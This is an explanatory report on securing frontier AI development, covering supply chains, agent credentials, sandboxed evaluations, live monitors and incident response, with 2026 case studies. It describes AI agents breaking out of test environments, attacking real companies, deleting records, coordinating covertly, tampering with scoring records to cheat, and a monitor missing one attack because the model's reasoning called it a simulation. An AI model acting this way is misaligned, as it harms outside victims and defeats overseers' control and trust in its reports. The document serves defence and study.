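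The 2026 campaign that hit Mistral also reached the devices of two OpenAI employees through an attack on TanStack's packages. Hardware keys offer little protection against code that runs after the laptop's owner has logged in. Mistral's own packages were contaminated, which shows how a company compromised through a supplier can become a risk to its customers.

Afterwards OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates. A signing certificate lets a Mac check that a program comes from the company it claims to come from. Someone who stole the signing key could make malware look like an OpenAI product. Although the problem was on two laptops, replacing the certificate affects everyone who uses the applications, because the company has to release them again with the new certificate, and older copies may stop working once the old one is no longer valid.

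### Controls on suppliers and their software

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component in a product, including those that other components depend on. When news of a poisoned package breaks, the company can use the inventory to find out within minutes whether and where it uses that version, although the inventory doesn't prevent an attack. Without one, engineers have to search project by project while stolen credentials may already be in use. The inventory has to include developers' laptops, since a package can do damage there without becoming part of a product.

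Pinning means that a project accepts only one exact version of each component, checked against a fingerprint of its contents, until somebody deliberately chooses another. This prevents malicious new releases from installing automatically, but it also holds back security fixes. Companies can also wait a few days before accepting any new release, in the hope that others find any problems first, but RAND's SL3 requires critical updates to be installed on staff devices within two days. A workable rule might be to delay ordinary releases by default and let the security team review and approve urgent fixes at once.

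Signed builds address a different weakness. Even if a component's published source code is clean, someone may have tampered with the finished package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades how well a producer can show where a package came from. Its levels for the build process are:

| Level | What the producer provides | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
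| 0 | Nothing | Any tampering |
| 1 | A record of how it built the package | Forging the record |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service creates and signs | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | The same from a hardened service, which separates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Malicious source code, or a flaw in the service itself |

A signature helps only if the customer's systems check it and reject packages that fail. Even at level 3, it shows where a package came from, not whether the code is safe. An attacker who gets malicious code into the genuine source can still obtain a valid record.

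Before signing a contract, the developer reviews the security of any supplier that will handle data or have accounts. A questionnaire takes little effort but relies on honest answers, so the riskiest suppliers should provide test results or allow an inspection. Companies that test models are among the riskiest, because a misconfigured test can put an AI agent in contact with outside systems. The contract can require the supplier to report a breach within a fixed number of hours, name everyone with access, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete the data when the work ends. These terms give the developer earlier warning and a claim for damages, but they don't stop an intruder, and a small supplier may be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

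Of these measures, separate credentials for each supplier and each of its staff probably improve security the most for the effort involved. If five suppliers share an account, the developer can't tell from the logs which of them misused it, and closing it interrupts the work of all five. The accounts should expire automatically, say every 30 days, unless someone at the developer renews them, because a contractor may not think to tell the developer when one of its staff leaves.

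## Controlling the company's own AI agents

An AI agent needs its own account for much the same reasons as a contractor does. It holds credentials, runs code and can reach internal systems, so the company has to decide what it may access and be able to revoke that access. Agents are harder to supervise than contractors because a company can start thousands of copies at once and they run overnight. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, single runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At one action every ten seconds, a 34-hour run contains about 12,000 actions, far more than staff can read as they happen.

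Chris Krebs, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, suggests in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that companies ask whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down quickly. A company whose agents use its engineers' logins will struggle to do either, because the log shows only the engineer's name and closing the account also stops the engineer's work.

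### Credentials and networks

A safer arrangement gives each task its own short-lived credential:

1. An engineer assigns a task, and a credential service checks that the engineer is allowed to do so.
2. The service issues a credential for that run only. It covers the files and tools the task needs, and never more than the engineer could use.
3. Every system the agent calls checks the credential and records both the run and the engineer who started it.
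4. The credential expires when the task ends or after a fixed time, whichever comes first.

An agent that acts every few seconds can do a lot in an hour, so a credential's narrow scope matters as much as its short life. Long runs need credential renewals, which shouldn't be automatic. Alternatively, a program outside the agent's environment can add the credential to each approved request. The agent then never holds the credential and can't leak it, though it can still misuse the requests that the program accepts.

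Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential to fetch software packages, according to the company's August 2026 technical report. This credential had the same drawback as an account shared by several suppliers, and OpenAI has since removed it from new workloads.

The network should block every connection except those to a short list of permitted services. The company also has to check where those services can connect, because an agent without an internet connection may still be able to reach the internet through an internal service that has one.

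### Test environments and live monitoring

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the model attacks a fictional target, usually without the safeguards that would make a public version refuse. Isolating the test environment is then the main way to protect everyone else.

A "no internet" setting is weak evidence that an environment is isolated. A program inside the environment should try to connect to the outside, while a separate monitor outside confirms that nothing gets through. Staff can test this check by opening a connection on purpose and seeing whether it raises an alarm. The check has to run before every evaluation because someone may have changed the configuration since the last one.

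A live monitor checks each action before the agent takes it and can block the action or end the run. An offline monitor reads the records later, which helps an investigation but is too late to prevent harm. Live monitoring is difficult because of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stops one action in 10,000, a run of 12,000 actions has about a 70 per cent chance of ending unnecessarily. Researchers will then want to loosen the monitor or turn it off.

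Each run also needs a named person who knows what it is for, can stop it without asking anyone, and has to approve a restart. Someone must cover for that person at night. If two companies run a test together, they should agree in writing which one checks the isolation. Otherwise, each may assume the other has done it.

### Anthropic's outside evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The exercises ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company.

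Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames an unexplained misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection. Both evidently believed that the environment was sealed, and neither checked thoroughly enough to find the connection.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
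- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from there to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It had found all three incidents by the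 next day.

The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, but for most evaluations the company had reviewed only a sample of the records, and only after the evaluations had finished. Even the July search missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company reported in September that it had found this case while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged, and found no further incidents as serious as these four.

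### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists the changes. The company had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones, but both had resumed by that date. It had also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, and some stayed closed until staff could review them. A new live monitor checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

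Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

- The environment is offline by default, apart from the connection to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the runs begin, the model itself tries to find weaknesses in the isolation. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and the model has to stop and report if it gets out.
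- The tester confirms that the task can be solved. Agents that face an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
- The instructions list the permitted targets, actions and networks, and phrase limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- A live monitor that knows these limits ends any run that breaks them and alerts a person.

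When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. Commitments alone wouldn't have exposed the open connection at Irregular, because both companies already thought it was closed. Verification before each run is therefore probably the most useful of these rules, provided someone keeps the result as evidence. Mistakes by an outside tester can affect several developers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Irregular was also the testing company in incidents involving OpenAI and Meta.

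In the same announcement, Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, not a new step as ITPro presented it, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff now used so many agents. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. Anthropic admits that this work failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

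### Which monitors would have worked

Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the three incidents from the July disclosure and found that the new live monitor reliably catches such behaviour. This is encouraging but not surprising, since Anthropic built that monitor after studying these incidents. The results are more informative for two monitors with other purposes: auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding product that checks actions before they run, and the offline monitor, which looks mainly for deliberate sabotage by a model.

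| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed it, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1 to about 50 per cent. With the internal research model, however, the reasoning revealed the harm. A developer should probably run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act if either check raises an alarm, even though this will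 produce more false alarms.

### OpenAI's plan for its research systems

OpenAI's incident started in its own research environment, where the isolation was meant to hold and failed. The plan of action in its August report assumes that any single machine, program or service may be compromised, including through a flaw that nobody knows about yet. It has four main parts for infrastructure:

- Network and access protections. Research clusters may connect only to approved destinations. High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, except for a restricted service that supplies stored web content where a task requires it. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop the work running inside from changing them.
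- Confined execution. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shields the real one underneath. Two separate layers limit its network access, one around the virtual machine and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can use.
- Automated testing. OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the research environment to find flaws and check that the controls still work.
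- Alerting. All research environments get the same basic monitoring, with extra sensors on individual machines and decoys that raise an alarm if anything touches them. OpenAI is also developing a tool that can stop every evaluation of a given type at once.

The two network layers follow RAND's principle of independent defences. Automated testing suits systems that change every day, but a clean result shows only that the model doing the testing found nothing. A more capable model might find something. Much of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI published it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls while other work needed further upgrades.

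OpenAI now also requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. Together, the two steps could take up to an hour. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for less than an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. People can't reliably prevent harm at that speed, which is why Anthropic's monitor blocks actions automatically. OpenAI says it is working on automatic shutdown for severe cases.

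### Security lapses or the models' conduct?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. The company also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. It later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also concluded that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

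There is a good case for this reading, because Anthropic had told the models to attack, told them everything was simulated, and set no limits on where they could look. The connection was already open, so the models didn't have to defeat any isolation. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

The models also carried on after seeing signs that their targets were real, which an open connection doesn't explain. Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and didn't stop the attack in any of them. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with clearer signs of a real environment, Mythos 5 behaved almost the same, and only unambiguous proof made it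 stop. The internal research model did stop, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, it stopped in only about 5 per cent of the attempts.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so this case is even harder to attribute to a configuration error.

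By 31 August, Anthropic held that both explanations applied. It described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: reasoning that distorts the evidence to justify continuing, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September it added that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what the models had written.

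Anthropic also simulated this kind of exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did harm also correctly described the situation as fake. Still, configuration does not easily explain the large difference between models, since they all faced the same kind of exercise.

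Training seems to account for part of this behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, that model attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did so. Anthropic also says it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without some exercises that teach a model to accept failure. Checking training tasks is therefore partly a security measure. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged problems such as broken tasks, or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, in more than 10 per cent of the training environments it was using.

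The evidence supports Anthropic's view that both the security and the models' conduct were at fault. A developer can verify isolation before a run much more easily than it can verify how a model will behave, so the isolation should hold even if the model behaves badly. Some measures against bad conduct are also easy to add. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its broken task before it attacked a real machine, but had no way to end the exercise. A working exit might have prevented that incident even with the connection open.

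Most of the evidence about the models' conduct comes from Anthropic itself, though the company has little reason to exaggerate faults in its own products. It has signed an agreement giving METR access to staff and records for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic is separate and covers how AI speeds up the company's research.

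## Detecting and responding to an incident

Incident response covers everything a company does from the first sign of trouble until its systems are working normally again and it has fixed what went wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general guide to it, SP 800-61. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the US legal definition of an incident. Under that definition, an incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without legal authority. A violation of the law or of the organisation's own security rules, or an imminent threat of one, also counts. An AI agent that goes online against those rules has therefore caused an incident, even if it has done no damage and nobody meant any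 harm.

### The response cycle

The 2012 version of the guide treated response as a separate job for a separate team, because most incidents were narrow and over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues therefore spread the work across the whole organisation and advise staff to pass on lessons as they learn them, without waiting for the incident to end. They leave it to each organisation to decide who has authority over what. An AI developer could divide it like this:

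| Stage | Main work | Who decides | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write the plan, list the assets, rehearse | Senior management | Versions of the plan, results of rehearsals |
| Detection | Compare alerts with written criteria for an incident | On-call responder | The alert, the logs around it, the reason for declaring an incident or not |
| Severity rating | Estimate the harm and the urgency | Incident lead | Each rating and the facts behind it |
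| Containment | Stop the incident from spreading | On-call responder for steps approved in advance; an executive for closing a major service | Copies of memory, disks and logs from before the change; the time of each action |
| Removal of the cause | Delete malware, close flaws, replace credentials | Incident lead, with the owners of the systems | Samples of malicious files, a list of affected machines and accounts |
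| Recovery | Restore clean systems and watch them | Head of security and the system's owner together | Results of integrity checks, the approval to restart |
| Review | Establish causes and assign improvements | Senior management | A timeline, a final report, a deadline for each improvement |

Preparation includes choosing the tools for an investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that companies have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers. An AI developer can use its own models, but it should not rely on the one it is investigating.

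Nelson and colleagues suggest rating an incident's severity by considering how important the affected system is, what has happened to operations and data, how far the attacker has got, who the attacker seems to be, and how hard recovery will be. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. They also distinguish between escalating an incident (giving it more people or time) and elevating it (involving higher-level managers); a team can escalate an incident but forget to elevate it.

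Responders also have to look for the same signs on systems that nobody has reported. If they skip this or do it superficially, they may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere. During containment, some companies move an intruder into a closed-off copy of the system to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to lawyers first and warn that the intruder may reach other systems while containment is delayed.

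Evidence is worth keeping even if nobody expects a prosecution, because responders need it to work out what happened. The records also need protection because they may describe unpatched flaws or name employees under suspicion.

### Incidents particular to AI developers

Containing a suspected theft of model weights helps only while the transfer is still under way, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Responders should therefore cut the connection as soon as they suspect theft and investigate afterwards. The most useful evidence is the record of how much data left, where it went and which accounts had access to the weights. An on-call responder should have the authority to cut research connections, but an executive may have to decide whether to stop serving customers.

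If someone has tampered with a model or dataset, the usual remedy is to restore a clean backup. The tampering may be months old, so recent backups may contain it too. The developer has to find the last version it can trust, then identify every model trained on the bad data and every model derived from those. Good test results don't prove that a model is clean, since a backdoor may respond only to one phrase. The head of research can judge the cost of retraining, but the head of security should have to agree before a suspect model returns to service. Both need the tampered version as evidence, so nobody should overwrite it.

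Developers regularly save the state of a training run and can usually continue from the last save after a pause. If a run uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 30-minute pause costs $20,000 in idle chips, plus the cost of redoing any work since the last save. That is little compared with the cost of a serious incident, so an on-call responder should be allowed to pause a run, and only senior research and security staff together should be allowed to restart it. Responders should copy the machines' memory before anyone shuts them down, because it may hold evidence that the saved model does not. OpenAI plans to set thresholds for bad behaviour during training that would lead to immediate containment, a correction during the run, or a correction before the next one.

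An agent acting outside its task may have many copies doing the same thing, so responders need to stop every run of that type, revoke the agents' credentials, and look for files or accounts that other agents could use later. The agents' account of events is weak evidence. In the Hugging Face case, agents sometimes tried to alter records of their actions to fool the automated scoring. OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors used, but a developer should still keep those logs where agents can't reach them.

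### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit software flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved correctly in OpenAI's own evaluations. Agents given these 198 tasks were especially likely to look for a way out of the test environment.

The trouble started in May, before that test, when agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around then. OpenAI did not identify the team in its report or explain what it did with the information.

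On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the run and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. Responders investigating the failure on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI put a rebuilt version online and reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

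From there the agents broke into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that others had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

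Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR and Redwood found a more specific motive. The agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks, and most wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that those answers would pass.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It published its first account of the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

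On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved before removing them from an outside storage account the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its own systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

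On 21 July, OpenAI announced its role in the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What a written rule would have required

Suppose OpenAI had adopted this rule before May:

- An agent that reaches a network or system outside its task has caused an incident.
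- The responder pauses all runs of that type within 30 minutes unless someone can show that the alarm is false, and informs the heads of security and research.
- Nobody restarts the runs until the company has explained how the agents got out and tested that they can't do it again.
- If another organisation reports an attack by AI agents, the company checks its own agents' activity.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | What the rule would have required |
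|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no pause | Declare an incident, pause the runs and inform both heads |
| 27 June | Responders knew that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network | On-call staff advised against stopping the run | Pause the runs, with no exception for a hacking test |
| 5–6 July | Responders knew that someone had taken over the package service; their leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance | Closed the known flaw and rebuilt the service | Connect the earlier sightings, brief the leaders and keep the runs paused |
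| 7 July | Staff knew of the earlier takeover but not of another way out | Resumed the evaluations | Test the isolation with similar agents before restarting |
| 17 July | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's break-in | Asked about OpenAI's data | Check where OpenAI's own agents had been connecting |
| 19–20 July | Responders knew that agents were attacking internal systems, then found the link to Hugging Face | Began stopping runs after five and a half hours | Stop them within 30 minutes |

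The decision on 27 June makes more sense than it appears to in the table, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks and exploit flaws, so the alert may have looked like normal test activity. But the agents were moving through OpenAI's own network, which should have set the alert apart. A rule based on where agents go is easier to apply than one based on whether they look aggressive.

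Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later it was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. OpenAI needed a rule requiring staff to report such findings to those leaders.

In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and acted as if this had removed the cause. But the agents still had a reason to get out and a service that connected them to the outside. Some also ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI reported that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. If a model has learned such behaviour, rebuilding the server doesn't remove it. Pausing earlier might also have prevented some of the learning, though nobody can say how much.

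Testing the isolation on 7 July might still have missed the new route, because the route used a flaw nobody knew about. The rule would have been more reliable in May and June, when agents were already doing something visibly forbidden.

### How fast was the response?

Three intervals describe the speed of a response. Time to detect runs from the start of the activity until someone notices it. Time to escalate runs from there until someone with enough authority takes charge, and time to contain runs until the company stops the spread. If OpenAI's first reported security incident, on 5 July, counts as the escalation, the intervals are:

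| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | First message between agents, 12 May | First internal sighting, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| Escalate | First internal sighting | Security incident opened, 5 July | About 40 days |
| Contain | Security incident opened | Containment begun, 20 July | 15 days |

By its own date for containment, OpenAI contained the incident about 55 days after the first internal sighting and 23 days after the June alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July (UTC) and had fully blocked new ones by 20 July. Escalation took up most of the 55 days, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem.

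Detection was still too slow after the agents found their second way out. They regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert came eleven days later, on 19 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. On Thursday 16 July, it reported that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which means two to five days after the first code ran on its servers. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

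Even the final response took long enough for the agents to do more damage. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping runs until 17:37. At about 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Pausing the runs within 30 minutes of the alert would have prevented this.

Response time also determines how useful an egress limit is. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by only about a week if the thief compressed it sixteenfold. To delay it by 55 days, the company would have to lower the limit to about 13 kilobytes a second. Responding within a day would improve security far more and disrupt less work.

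Companies often report average response times, which can hide the worst case. If a team contains 99 incidents in an hour each and one in 55 days, the average is about 14 hours and the median is one hour. The team should also report its slowest serious incident. It should measure response time from the first sighting, even if the person on call decided no action was necessary. Otherwise a quickly dismissed alert, like the one on 27 June, improves the figures.

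### OpenAI's changes and its critics

OpenAI's August report includes a plan to change who responds to misbehaving agents and how. The company is adding a procedure for such cases to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan:

- A scale of severity will determine which behaviour staff have to escalate. The examples include trying to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security.
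- Reports from employees will follow a set path, as will alerts from automated monitors. In May, people noticed the problem first.
- The plan will name the teams that have to take part, including security and safety staff.
- It will specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

These changes address the right weaknesses, because such a scale would have required staff to escalate both the May sighting and the June alert. When OpenAI published the report, however, it was still developing the scale and described much of the rest as future work. The company also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so the new monitoring will help only if someone is required to act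 on its alerts.

A developer can't be sure that it has stopped every running version of a model unless it can quickly list them all. OpenAI's shutdown after the incident exposed this weakness. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the attack had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had since identified.

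According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Critics have focused on OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had not added monitoring to the package service after learning that agents were exploiting it. His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit welcomed the report but thought it made OpenAI look worse, and she criticised the company for giving other defenders so little practical advice.

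OpenAI concluded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." IANS misquoted "could have" as "should have", which would mean OpenAI was admitting that staff had failed to do something required of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Forlini both quote the sentence correctly.

The critics are right to call this a response failure, even though the models' behaviour and the weak isolation caused the incident. OpenAI can fairly argue that warnings look clearer in hindsight, and its staff could not have known in May that agents would attack another company in July. But they didn't need to predict the attack to see that agents were using the internet without permission. The public evidence doesn't settle whether this was negligence in the legal sense.

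Some of that evidence is missing. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the May sighting, the June decision or the first repair. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and that review could explain why the on-call staff let the run continue.

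### A playbook for suspected weight theft

A playbook lists the steps for handling one kind of incident so that responders don't have to work them out during the incident. The one below adapts NIST's general cycle to model weights. It begins as soon as someone makes an unapproved copy of the weights, an unusual amount of data leaves a system that holds them, an unknown machine uses a credential that gives access to them, or an outsider credibly claims to have them.

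In the first hour, the aim is to stop any transfer without destroying evidence.

1. The on-call responder declares an incident at the highest severity, starts a written log and names an incident lead. The lead can lower the rating once there is evidence for doing so.
2. The responder blocks outgoing connections from the affected systems but leaves the machines running, because switching them off erases their memory. This needs no further approval. If the block would interrupt service to customers, an executive on call has ten minutes to find an alternative. After that, the responder goes ahead.
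3. The response team moves its discussion to a separate channel, since an intruder may be reading the company's chat service.
4. Staff end open sessions, suspend the suspect accounts and freeze new requests for access to the weights. They also stop automatic deletion of logs and copy the logs and memory to storage that the suspect accounts can't reach.
5. The incident lead calls the head of security, the owner of the model and a lawyer, who checks which legal deadlines for reporting have started.

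By the end of the first day, the company should know whether a theft is confirmed, possible or ruled out.

1. Investigators compare the amount of data that left with the smallest useful copy of the model. If sixteenfold compression is possible, 63 gigabytes could contain a whole one-terabyte model. Logs can rule out a theft only if they cover every route, including removable disks and partners' data centres.
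2. They check every copy in the inventory. If the missing copy was encrypted, they find out whether the key server released its key.
3. They search other systems for the same accounts, addresses and files, and ask cloud providers to do the same.
4. If an employee is under suspicion, only a small group knows. It includes human resources and a lawyer, and the company restricts the person's access before anyone questions them.
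5. The chief executive, with advice from security and legal staff, decides whom to tell beyond those the law requires. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain important software may need an early warning.

In the first week, the company removes the cause and prepares for the possibility that someone else is running its model.

1. Engineers rebuild the affected machines from verified copies and replace every credential that the intruder could have reached. They also encrypt the remaining weights with new keys.
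2. The head of security and the owner of the model approve the restart together. Before they do, someone outside the repair team tries to repeat the theft. Outgoing traffic stays under a stricter limit while staff watch for a second attempt.
3. Analysts look for the model in public repositories and on criminal markets. They can send the same test questions to a suspicious service and to their own model and compare the answers. If they obtain a copy of the weights, a hidden mark may show where it came from.
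4. If the theft is confirmed, the company asks hosting services to take down public copies, which may slow their spread but won't end it.
5. The incident lead writes the first timeline, with the times to detect, escalate and contain, and records what each decision-maker knew. Senior management assigns every improvement to a named person with a deadline.

The company should rehearse the first hour of an incident at least twice a year, including once at night without warning the person on call. It should measure how long it takes from the alert until the connection is cut.

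## What the law requires: security measures and incident reports

After a suspected theft, a lawyer has to work out quickly which reporting deadlines have started. Four sets of rules apply specifically to developers of the most advanced models: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The European rules go into much more detail about security than the American laws, which mostly require companies to publish their own plans and follow them.

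### Which companies are covered

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the Act, opens with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

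The three American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 calculations, and count later fine-tuning towards it. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and has to report serious incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and it then also has to publish a safety framework. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

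### What security the laws require

Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the European Union's *General-purpose AI models*. The Code of Practice partly defines this phrase, but the Code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

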